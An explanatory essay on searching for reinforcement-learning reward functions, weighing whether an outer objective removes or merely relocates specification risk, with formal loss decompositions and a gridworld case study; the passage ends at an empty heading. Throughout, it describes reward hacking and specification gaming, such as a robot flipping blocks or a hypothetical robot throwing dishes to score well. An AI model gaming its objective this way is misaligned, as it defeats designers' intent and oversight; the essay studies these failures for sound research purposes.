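# Whether Searching for a Reward Function Removes Specification Risk or Moves It

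## Training rewards, outer objectives and how a reward is searched for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more of a number called reward. For example, the agent might control a household robot that clears the dinner table and loads the dishwasher. Many times a second, it reads the cameras and joint sensors and picks a movement using a rule called its policy. After each movement, another piece of software computes the reward and passes it to the learning algorithm. The sum of the rewards over an evening is the return. (Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that earlier rewards count for more.) Training gradually changes the policy to raise the expected return. The learning algorithm receives no other information about what the owner wants, so if the robot should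 not break plates, either the reward has to reflect that or careful handling has to follow from something the reward does reflect.

Someone has to write the reward, and the obvious one for this job is 1 when every dish is in the rack and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning that it rarely gives feedback. An untrained robot will almost never load a whole dishwasher, so every attempt ends with a return of 0 and no policy looks better than any other. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, such as a little for moving the gripper towards a plate, a little more for closing on it, and more again for lifting it. It is far easier to learn from, but each term is someone's guess about what leads to a loaded dishwasher. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral dissertation on choosing rewards, gives a chess example. Rewarding wins and punishing losses gives sparse feedback.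 Adding a reward for capturing the opponent's queen makes the feedback denser, although capturing queens is not the goal of the game.

When a reward function is a wrong guess at what its designer wants, an agent can score highly through behaviour the designer did not want. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. Specification risk is the risk that an agent does well on the written objective but badly on what its author meant. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a weaker learning algorithm might never find such a trick and so end up closer to what the designer meant,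 which makes correct specification more important as algorithms improve.

### Two levels

People who write rewards by hand rarely get them right the first time. A robot given a bonus for keeping its gripper close to a plate might learn to hover there and collect the bonus. The designer then notices, edits the reward and trains the robot again. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by this kind of manual trial and error. The designer is already using two standards, the reward that the robot trains on and the standard by which they judged the hovering to be a failure.

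Reward search means handing the trial and error to a machine, and for that the second standard has to become something a machine can compute. It helps to have fixed names for the three things in play:

- The **training reward**, *R*, is the function whose sum the agent learns to maximise. In a reward search, *R* is the thing being looked for.
- The **outer objective**, *F*, is the score that decides between candidate rewards. It depends only on how the trained agent behaves. For the robot it might be the share of 100 test evenings that end with every dish in the rack.
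- The **designer's intent**, *U*, is how good the behaviour really is by the designer's lights. It covers the dishes, and also the wine glasses, the wet floor and the cat, and nobody ever writes all of it down.

The search problem is then

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[F(A(R))]$$

which reads most easily from the inside out. *A* is the whole training procedure, including the learning algorithm, the environment and the amount of practice, so *A(R)* is the policy that comes out of training on *R*. *F* scores that policy. Luck plays a part in training and often in the environment too, hence the expected value. $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of rewards that the search may consider, and $R^*$ is a member of that class with the highest expected score.

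Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) set up the problem this way in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, with evolution as their model. *F* is the animal's reproductive success, and *R* is its inborn pleasures and pains. The animal learns from *R* during its life, while selection across many lives and environments favors rewards that increase *F*. The search for a good policy given a reward is therefore nested inside a search for a good reward.

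The score does not include the return the agent earns under *R*. A candidate reward that leads the robot to earn enormous returns by hovering gets an *F* of zero, and the search rejects it. The formula also leaves out *U*. Sorg acknowledges this, writing that a first attempt at a driving agent might punish crashes and reward arrival, and that the car may then drive along the hard shoulder because nobody told it not to. He treats finding out what designers actually want as a separate problem and assumes for the dissertation that they know their own preferences, so the mathematics of reward search starts from an *F* that is already correct.

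### One turn of the loop

Nobody can solve the formula directly for a problem of any real size, so practical methods repeatedly propose some rewards, train on each, score the results with *F* and revise the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, gives a real example of one iteration. The method was Ma and colleagues' Eureka, in which a language model writes rewards as code, and the task was to make a simulated robot arm press a button.

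The language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed a check for coding errors. Eureka trained a separate policy on each one for a million simulated steps, then scored the policy by *F*, which here was the rate at which it successfully pressed the button. The scores ranged from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the language model a record of how that reward's terms (for reaching, pressing and staying centred) had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version to start the next turn.

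One model wrote all eight candidate rewards for the same task, and finding out which of them worked took eight full training runs. This amount of training is the main drawback of the approach. The method records the separate terms because *F* alone gives little guidance on how to improve a reward. As Ma and colleagues note, a success rate by itself does not show why a reward worked or failed.

### Why not train on *F* itself?

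Using *F* directly as the training reward, without an outer search, sometimes works. One reason it often doesn't is the sparseness already described, since outer objectives tend to be success rates, wins or totals that arrive at the end. Sparseness is little problem for the outer search, which needs only one number per trained policy, but the learner inside it needs guidance along the way.

A more formal difference is that *F* can be any function of the agent's whole history, whereas a standard training reward must be given at each step, based on what just happened. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly when a goal can be expressed as such a reward. If a designer's preferences between histories satisfy the four classical axioms of rational choice, then some numerical score over whole histories represents them. Turning that score into a step-by-step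 reward requires a fifth axiom, about preferences between histories that begin with the same event. A goal that breaks the fifth axiom can still serve as an *F*, but no standard training reward expresses it exactly.

The more surprising reason is the agent's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that an agent with limited foresight, memory or learning time can do better on *F* when it trains on something else. Their clearest experiment puts a simulated bird in a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. *F* is the rate at which the bird eats worms. The bird plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst starting point it needs to look eight steps ahead to see a meal.

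Suppose the bird can look only three steps ahead and its reward is *F* itself, one point per worm. When the worm is more than three steps away, every move looks equally worthless, so the bird wanders at random. The alternative rewards added a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken from its current square. The bonus has no value to the designer, but it makes the bird search the corridors systematically until a worm comes into range. Sorg and his colleagues searched for the best mix of worm points and bonus at each planning depth from zero to nine. At depth zero the reward made no difference, because a bird that does not plan acts at random. At intermediate depths, the best mix did much better than worm points alone, and in some cases matched or beat a worm-only bird that could look two steps further. At depths eight and nine it had no advantage.

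A limit on what the agent can see has a similar effect. In a second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit but could not see the worm until it stood on the same square. When rewarded only for eating, it ate on average fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate about 1,200. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the bird got stuck because its learned model kept predicting food where it had found food before. The best reward the search found put nearly seven times as much weight on the bonus as on eating, and with it the bird ate about 14,900 worms.

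Limited time can even make the best training reward reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg built a world in which worms are easy to find and fish are hard to catch, because the agent has to carry a worm across the grid as bait without eating it. The designer's objective, *F*, gives 1 point for a fish and 0.04 for a worm. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, which are too short for the agent to benefit from learning to fish, the best training reward was strongly positive for worms and strongly negative for fish, which kept the agent from spending its time on that learning. Someone who saw only this reward would conclude that the designer wanted the agent to avoid fish. From 26,000 steps onwards, the signs swapped.

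An agent without such limits would gain nothing from a reward other than *F*. Sorg and colleagues conjectured this in 2010, and in Sorg's dissertation it follows from the definitions, because an unlimited agent that receives *F* as its reward already achieves the highest possible *F*. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) remark in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* that all real reinforcement learning agents have limits of computation, representation or data. Still, the argument implies that this particular benefit should shrink as agents get better at planning and learning.

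An older and more cautious way to help a struggling learner is to add hints to its reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such hints don't change which policy is best if each one is, in essence, the change in some measure of progress. A robot then gains nothing overall by picking up a plate and putting it back where it was. But the proof covers only the best policy, which a limited agent may never reach. Sorg found agents for which no reward of this form was as good as one chosen freely. Searching a wider class of rewards can therefore reach higher scores on *F*, but it loses this guarantee.

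A weaker assurance remains. If the class $\mathcal{R}$ contains a direct translation of *F* into a reward, then by definition the best reward in the class does at least as well on *F* as that translation. This assurance covers only performance on *F*, and it holds only for the true optimum, which real searches approximate.

### Four ways to search

Methods differ mostly in how they generate the next candidate. **Exhaustive search** tries every reward on a grid of possible values. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rewards this way for an agent that had to open boxes to get food. **Evolutionary search** keeps the rewards that score well, then varies and recombines them to produce new candidates. Niekum, Barto and Spector did this in 2010 with small reward programs. **Gradient-based search** works out which small change to the reward's parameters would raise *F* and makes that change. *Reward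 Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) applies this method while the agent is acting. In **search by a language model**, as in Eureka, the model reads a description of the task and the environment's code, writes rewards as programs, and rewrites them based on the results.

The search method also affects how strange the winning reward can be. In the bird experiments, a person picked the reward's two terms and the search only set their weights, so the result was easy to read even where it was odd. A language model can include anything in a reward that it can write as code, and a neural network reward may have no readable terms.

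In all of these methods, a person still has to supply *F*, or at least decide what will stand in for it. The question is whether searching for a reward makes an agent less likely to do what someone wrote down instead of what they wanted, or whether the same mistake can happen one level up, in *F*, while the agent trains on a reward that nobody wrote and perhaps nobody can read.

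## The argument that the risk only moves, and the reply

Critics of reward search say that it cannot remove specification risk, because a person still has to write *F*. As a list of premises, this relocation argument runs:

1. People write *F*, and it leaves out part of *U*.
2. The search keeps whichever candidates score highest on *F*. If some behaviour scores well on *F* and badly on *U*, a thorough search will tend to find it.
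3. The training reward that the search produces is harder to read than one a person would have written.
4. So the total specification risk does not fall. It moves from *R* to *F*, and the agent also ends up training on a reward that people can't easily inspect.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts write rewards for a toy task with a known measure of success. They acknowledge that finding such a measure is itself a hard problem in many settings. Searches over things other than rewards support Premise 2. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, guided by a scoring function that the user supplies. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, one user describes a search that created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Whether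 Premise 3 holds depends on the method, as the bird's readable two-term reward showed.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. They imply that *F* can be wrong and that *R* can be opaque, but they leave open whether the error in *F* is smaller than the error people would have made by writing *R* themselves. To conclude that total risk does not fall, the critic also has to assume that a good *F* is at least as hard to write and check as a good *R*.

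### The checkability reply

Defenders of reward search deny that assumption. Their premises are:

1. *F* scores outcomes, so its author doesn't need to know how the agent should do the task or what each step is worth.
2. *F* can therefore be short, and people can read it.
3. People can test *F* on finished behaviour, by watching trained agents and asking whether the ones with high scores are the good ones.
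4. One correction to *F* applies to every candidate reward.
5. So people are more likely to find and fix an error in *F* than an error in a dense *R*, and moving the risk to *F* reduces it.

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well a simple *F* works. For a simulated humanoid, the objective might be to travel as far as possible, while the usual hand-tuned reward balances speed and time spent alive against penalties for control effort and impacts. They searched for better weights on the terms of such rewards, with either the plain objective (distance travelled, or height reached for a standing-up task) or the hand-tuned reward as the outer objective. On the humanoid's travelling task, agents selected for distance alone travelled furthest. On the other tasks the two outer objectives gave comparable results, so the hand-tuning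 had added little.

The main support for premise 1 is that people are bad at assigning rewards to individual steps. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world where it had to eat as often as possible but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The measure of success was simply the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Yet 53% of the experts submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in every layout of the grid, usually because they rated how good each situation was and forgot that the agent adds up the ratings. One expert gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever.

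Premise 2 is harder to defend, because *F* is often short only because it leaves things out. Faust and colleagues point out that a humanoid could run while flailing its arms, or roll along the ground. In their standing-up task, the agent selected for height rose steadily to just above kneeling, while the one selected on the hand-tuned sum repeatedly jumped and fell. The plain height objective produced better behaviour, but neither humanoid stood up.

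*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes between three errors, which are giving the right considerations the wrong weights, using the wrong measure for the right concept, and measuring over too narrow a domain. An *F* with one term avoids the first error because it has no weights to get wrong. It can still use "in the rack" as a measure of "safely put away" and ignore everything that happens outside the kitchen.

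Premises 3 and 4 depend on somebody looking for loopholes. A critique step checked AlphaEvolve users' scoring functions for known loopholes before the search began. It caught many of the common ones, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that new ones still often emerged during the search. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of this kind, advises continuing to distrust a new objective even after extensive experiments. A correction to *F* applies to every candidate at once, but the search then has to resume against the corrected *F* and may find another loophole.

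### Compared with what?

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing reward search with different alternatives.

| Approach | What people write | What the agent trains on | What decides between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on *F* directly | *F* | *F* | Nothing, as there is only one |
| Dense reward by hand | *R* | *R* | The designer's impression of the behaviour |
| Reward search | *F* and the class of rewards to search | The *R* that the search finds | *F* |

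If the alternative is to train on *F* directly, both approaches use the same *F*. The search then adds no new error to *F*, but it does add an *R* that may be hard to read. So if direct training works well, searching is the worse choice for specification risk. Direct training would have worked in Booth and colleagues' grid world, because every available learning algorithm could learn from the one-line measure, yet 97% of the experts still added hints.

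But people usually turn to reward search because direct training fails, and when it fails, a robot learns neither to load a dish nor to cheat at the task. Like a stronger learning algorithm, the search can let the agent exploit errors that were already in *F*. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards, and five led to reward hacking. In some cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent's model was large enough. So the critic can say that search makes the existing errors in *F* matter more, although it doesn't create them.

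If the alternative is a dense reward written by hand, reward search means writing *F* instead. This helps if *F* is less likely to be wrong than the dense reward, or if its errors are easier to notice. The outer score also rejects rewards like the one that led the robot to hover. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that language models had written for 20 tasks with robot hands. Agents earned high returns while failing the task with 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of those from URDP, a similar method.

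On the other hand, a designer who works by hand compares the behaviour with *U*, or at least with an impression of it. Someone who sees the robot throwing plates into the rack will object, even if no written score mentions throwing. An automated search removes this check. Faust and colleagues trained up to 1,000 agents per search, too many for a person to watch. Someone can still watch the winner, which takes little effort and restores a good part of what the automation removed.

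### Where the loss comes from

A little algebra shows which errors each side is talking about. Let *p* be the policy that comes out of the search, and let *p\** be the best available policy by the designer's intent. The designer loses *U*(*p\**) − *U*(*p*) by ending up with *p*. Put *F* and *U* on the same scale, say from 0 to 1. Adding and subtracting *F*(*p\**) and *F*(*p*) leaves the loss unchanged, and the terms regroup as

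$$U(p^*) - U(p) = [U(p^*) - F(p^*)] + [F(p^*) - F(p)] + [F(p) - U(p)]$$

The bracket on the left is the amount by which *F* underrates the best policy. It is positive if *F* omits something that makes *p\** good, such as care with the wine glasses.

The middle bracket is the shortfall of the search, measured by *F*. It is positive if the search or the learning algorithm failed to reach a policy that scores as well as *p\**. That includes the case where every reward in the search space leads to bad behaviour, which even a perfect *F* can't fix. It is negative if *p* outscores *p\**, which can only happen if *F* overrates *p* or underrates *p\**, since *p\** is at least as good by *U*.

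The bracket on the right is the amount by which *F* overrates the policy the search found, and specification gaming shows up there. The relocation argument is mainly about this bracket. Its second premise is that a search which pushes *F*(*p*) up will tend to make the bracket large.

According to the checkability reply, people can keep the outer two brackets small. If *F* never differs from *U* by more than ε, each of those brackets is at most ε, so the total loss is at most 2ε plus the shortfall of the search. *F* can therefore be imperfect, but it must be close to *U* for the policies that matter, including the strange ones a search might find.

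*R* doesn't appear anywhere in the identity. It affects the loss only through the policy it produces, so as long as the agent works in the conditions under which *F* scored it, an unreadable reward costs nothing extra. Once conditions change, there is another loss to add. If *U*<sub>new</sub>(*p*) is how good the policy is in the new conditions, then

$$U(p^*) - U_{\text{new}}(p) = \text{the three brackets} + [U(p) - U_{\text{new}}(p)]$$

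The same term covers a designer who keeps *R* and trains a new agent on it somewhere else. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe the problem for hand-written rewards. A designer checks that a reward works in the scenarios they think of, but the agent then meets others, such as a new type of terrain, where the same reward produces behavior the designer didn't intend. A search has the same weakness because it can only select on the scenarios in which it computes *F*.

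Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested this directly. Agents had to solve small puzzles with keys and doors, and the search looked for a bonus to add to the puzzle's own reward. Each candidate bonus consisted of only twelve numbers and treated four kinds of event, such as picking something up or opening a door, as needs the agent could satisfy. *F* was the average success rate over training. After the search, Metoyer retrained agents on the winning bonus in a world with one extra action that satisfied all the needs at once and required nothing else of the agent. Average success on one puzzle fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents trained with no bonus had reached 0.286.

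The search could not have rejected the bonus for this flaw, because the free action did not exist during the search. But Metoyer predicted the collapse before the test, because he could calculate from the twelve numbers that one press at the start of an episode would earn 0.64, the most the bonus can give in a whole episode. Legibility is useful in practice because reading a reward can reveal failures in conditions that *F* never covered. New conditions don't always cause a loss. On a puzzle that the search had not used, agents averaged 0.457 with the same bonus and 0.004 without it.

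Switching to a new learning algorithm also changes the conditions. One of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another, and a large gap remained when they repeated the test with more runs. A reward search tunes *R* to one particular training procedure, so the reward it selects may need retesting whenever that procedure changes.

### A worked example

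Suppose a search for the dishwashing robot's reward has produced three trained policies. *F* is again the share of test evenings with every dish in the rack. The table shows the values of *U* that the designer would assign after careful inspection.

| Policy | *F* | *U* | *F* after adding a breakage check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, slow and careful | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B, quicker, a little rough | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
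| C, throws the dishes in | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The search picks C. The best policy is B, so the designer loses 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. *F* overrates B by 0.05, which enters the identity as −0.05. The shortfall of the search is 0.85 − 0.95 = −0.10, and *F* overrates C by 0.65. These three terms add up to 0.50. The search found the policy that *F* scores highest, so the whole problem lies in how *F* scored C. A search that stopped after A and B would have given the designer a better robot.

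Now the designer watches C break plates and changes *F* to count an evening only if nothing breaks. C's score drops to 0.40, the search picks B, and the loss is zero. *F* still differs from *U*, overrating C by 0.10 and B by 0.05, but the correction only had to push C's score below B's. The designer also didn't have to decide how heavily to penalize a broken plate relative to the reward for a successful grasp, as they would have if they were adding a breakage penalty to a dense reward.

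Defenders will say that one line fixed the problem in this example, but critics will reply that the designer knew which line to add only because the damage was already visible on the kitchen floor.

### Lucky winners

So far the example has treated *F* as known exactly. In practice it is an estimate from a limited number of trials, and picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general.

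The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose *N* candidates are equally good, and each measured score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The search keeps the highest score, so on average it overrates the winner by σ times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula, which for the largest draw reduces to

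$$m_N = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \phi(x) \, dx$$

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single draw falls below *x*. For 8 candidates *m* is about 1.4, and for 80 it is about 2.4. If each robot has a true success rate of 50% and gets 100 test evenings, σ is 5 percentage points. The best of 8 will then look about 7 points better than it is, and the best of 80 about 12 points better.

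The assumptions that the candidates are equally good and that the noise is normal matter a lot. The overestimate is largest when candidates are equally good, because real differences in quality reduce the role of luck. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves this for a closely related setting. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for candidates that differ. If a share λ of the variation in scores reflects real quality, the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − λ), so it is about 30% smaller when λ is one half. Noise that isn't normal can make the overestimate considerably larger. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) quotes a bound showing that independent noise with the same distribution for every candidate can inflate the winner's score by up to 1.8 standard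 deviations with 8 candidates and 6.3 with 80.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in a similar search, where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unseen questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

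Metoyer's reward search provides less clear evidence. It used two methods, an adaptive one that concentrates on promising regions and a random one, and trained only three agents per puzzle for each candidate reward. He then took the three best rewards from each method and trained new agents on them with fresh random seeds. Scores for the adaptive search's three fell by between 0.10 and 0.18, as one would expect if luck had helped them get selected. But the random search's three all improved, which lucky selection wouldn't explain, and they finished ahead of the adaptive search's three. Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty.

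Errors of this kind are the easy ones to fix. If the candidates are equally good, the designer gets a misleading score, but the robot is no worse. Otherwise, luck can put a worse candidate first, and the designer ends up with a worse robot. Testing the finalists again on new evenings corrects the score and often leads to a better choice.

Retesting doesn't help with a loophole, because C would throw the dishes on the fresh evenings too and score 0.95 again. Selection acts similarly on such persistent errors, since a candidate can reach the top by being good or by having an unusually large gap between *F* and *U*. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses what happens as selection gets stricter, treating the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, a higher score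 remains a sign of better quality even under very strict selection, but the sign weakens as selection tightens. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top scorers.

So whether more search is dangerous depends on how extreme the worst errors in *F* are. A lot of search can be safe if *F* is slightly wrong everywhere, but may not be if *F* is right almost everywhere and has a single large loophole, like the one C found.

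### When can a search not game *F*?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what it would take to rule out gaming altogether. Take two reward functions, and write *J*<sub>1</sub>(π) and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

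$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ then raises the agent's return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If the set contains no two such policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable, and optimising one can never reduce the return under the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. If the written reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The owner's ranking is the opposite, so the pair of written and true rewards is hackable. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it is safe even though it leaves out the kitchen, because it never ranks two plans in the opposite order to the owner. This assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

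This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else with one that cleans only the attic, and only half the time. The written reward gives the first robot 0 and the second 0.5, while the owner would give the first 1 and the second 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open set, roughly a region where one can adjust a policy slightly in any direction and stay inside. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them ranks no policy above any other. The set of all randomised policies contains such a region. So does the set of policies that come within any fixed distance of the best return, which means that considering only agents that are already good doesn't help.

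Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so under each reward function, return increases in a particular direction in the space of those frequencies. If the directions for two reward functions differ, some small change in the frequencies raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. In an open set of policies, the agent can make that change.

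With *F* as one reward and *U* as the other, the theorem implies that no simplified *F* is safe against every possible search. It covers only finite environments and goals that a step-by-step reward can express. The theorem is good support for the relocation argument's second premise, but it applies equally to a dense reward written by hand and to training on *F* directly, so it is no reason to prefer either of them to a reward search.

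Defenders can also point to a companion theorem about finite sets of policies. If the policies don't all behave the same way, there is always an *F* that ranks them differently from *U*, still distinguishes between some of them, and is unhackable. A reward search compares a finite number of trained policies, perhaps 8 or 80, and *F* only has to avoid misordering those. In the dishwashing example, the corrected *F* put A, B and C in the same order as *U* even though two of its three numbers were wrong. But nobody knows in advance which policies the search will produce, so the designer can check only afterwards whether *F* misorders them.

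Hackability also means only that a harmful switch exists, not that training is likely to make it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect rewards in many small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell with further optimisation.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that people should treat learned rewards as aids for training a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before using it. Reward search already uses *R* this way and validates the policy with *F*. But when the search has picked the winner from thousands of candidates by their *F* scores, a high *F* is weak evidence that the winner is good, so the designer needs a test that the search has not used.

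## A gridworld where the best reward differs from the goal

The 2009 experiment by Singh and colleagues is a good first test of the two positions because it is small enough to check by hand. Inner walls divide its six-by-six grid into four rooms joined by gaps. One corner always has food and another always has water. These corners differ from one agent's life to the next but stay the same within a life. At each step the agent tries to move one square, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating keeps it fed for a single step. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average. To keep eating, the agent therefore has to travel back and forth between the food and the water.

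*F* is the number of steps, in a lifetime of 75,000, on which the agent is not hungry, and it doesn't depend on thirst. Each candidate reward was a table of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Singh and colleagues trained agents on 3,240 of these tables with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. For each table, they averaged *F* over many lifetimes with different layouts.

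The winning table gives −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, and 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. Agents trained on it learned to go back and forth between the water and the food.

Singh and colleagues compared this table with two kinds of reward that, like *F*, depend only on hunger. The simpler kind gives some reward for being fed and none otherwise. The other kind allows any two numbers, one for fed and one for hungry, so it can penalize hunger. Many of the 3,240 tables beat the best reward of either kind, and the best reward of the simpler kind did very poorly.

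### Why a thirst penalty helps

Part of the gain comes from exploration and is unrelated to thirst. The agent's estimates all start close to zero. If each hungry step gives a small negative reward, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. If hungry steps give zero reward, the estimates stay where they started until the first meal, which the agent can get only by happening to drink, reach the right corner before thirst returns, and then eat. Singh and colleagues think this is probably why the simplest rewards did so badly.

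The rest comes from the gap between the two hungry values, −0.01 and −0.05. Singh and colleagues call this gap of 0.04 the thirst penalty. Without it, the agent gets no sign that drinking was useful until it reaches the food and eats, which takes a walk of 5 to 16 steps depending on the layout. Q-learning needs many trips to pass the credit for a meal back along that route. With the penalty, a drink improves the reward from the next step and for ten steps on average, which adds up to about 0.4. That is a little less than the reward for one meal, and a successful trip to the food usually brings several meals.

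Every table that beat the best hunger-only reward had a positive thirst penalty. Only a narrow range of penalties helped, and performance peaked sharply at 0.04. Some tables kept agents free of thirst much more of the time than the best table did, but those agents ate too rarely.

A rough calculation shows how a larger penalty goes wrong. Suppose moves never fail, the food is *D* steps from the water, and the agent turns back as soon as it gets thirsty. It reaches the food still able to eat with probability 0.9<sup>*D*</sup>, and then gets ten meals on average before thirst returns. The average meal pays 0.55 (the next part explains why), which is 0.56 more than a step spent standing at the water. Against this, a trip includes 11(1 − 0.9<sup>*D*</sup>) hungry, thirsty steps on average, and each one costs the penalty *p*. Leaving the water is worthwhile only if

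$$10 \cdot 0.9^{D} \cdot 0.56 \;>\; 11\,(1 - 0.9^{D})\,p$$

This holds for penalties up to about 0.7 when the food is 5 steps away, and up to about 0.1 when it is 16 steps away. So in the most spread-out layout, an agent that learned perfectly with a penalty of 0.2 would spend its life drinking and score zero on *F*. The winning penalty is well below the limit in every layout. The range of penalties that helped in the experiment was narrower than these limits allow, perhaps because an agent that learns early to stay near the water has too little time left to unlearn it.

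### Reading the winning table

This *F* is close to ideal for defenders of reward search because it is one line long and an agent can score on it only by eating. But the grid contains nothing else for a designer to care about, so *F* and *U* coincide almost by construction. The experiment shows that a short *F* can be right when the task is this simple, and critics of reward search never denied that.

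The best reward function is just as short but harder to read. It gives twice as much reward for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty. Someone who saw only the table might think the agent was supposed to eat while thirsty, which the rules don't allow.

The agent can be fed and thirsty only when thirst returns on the same step as a meal, which should happen at about one meal in ten. The agent can't change those odds. A meal therefore earns an average reward of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55, and any other pair of values with the same weighted average would make the same policies best. For example, the reward could be 0.55 in both states, or it could be 0.1 for fed and thirsty and 0.6 for fed and not thirsty, which reverses which state has the higher reward.

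That argument is an inference from the rules of the grid. Singh and colleagues did not test it, and they left the fed states out of their analysis of thirst because those states are so rare. If the argument is right, the odd order of the two values is probably an accident. Several pairs would have scored about equally well, and small differences in luck or learning speed may have decided which pair scored highest.

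The order would matter in a grid where a thirsty agent can eat but going without water slowly harms it. An agent trained on the winning table would earn 1.0 per step for eating while thirsty and only 0.5 for eating after a drink, so the reward itself would discourage drinking. The agent would score very well on *F*. An agent trained directly on *F* would also avoid water, but only because drinking takes time away from eating. The search would therefore have added a second fault to the one already in *F*, although a person could have noticed it by reading the four numbers before moving the agent to this world.

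*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes a related problem, in which a reward learned from data can have a low error on that data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training leads the agent into situations that the data rarely covered. In the gridworld, the search had plenty of evidence about the two hungry values but almost none about how the two fed values should differ.

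The four numbers in the 2009 table are about as easy to read as a reward gets. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used an evolutionary search to find rewards for the same grid in the form of small programs. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best of them beat the 2009 table. Niekum attributes this to evolution's ability to refine the values, while the earlier search had to choose from a fixed list. Programs that could also use the agent's position did slightly better still, although they lagged behind for about the first ten generations. When Niekum added two or four random whole numbers as irrelevant inputs, evolution slowed relatively little.

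Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, expected such searches to be most useful when environments vary or change over time, or when agents have short lives. A note in W. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming describes their gains as slight in an unchanging environment and larger with changing environments and short lives. So in the basic grid, a much more expressive class of rewards improved *F* only slightly, and the rewards were less legible. Niekum's two-page paper plots the scores but doesn't print any of the evolved programs, so a reader can't check them for oddities like the one in the 2009 table.

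### The same grid with other learners

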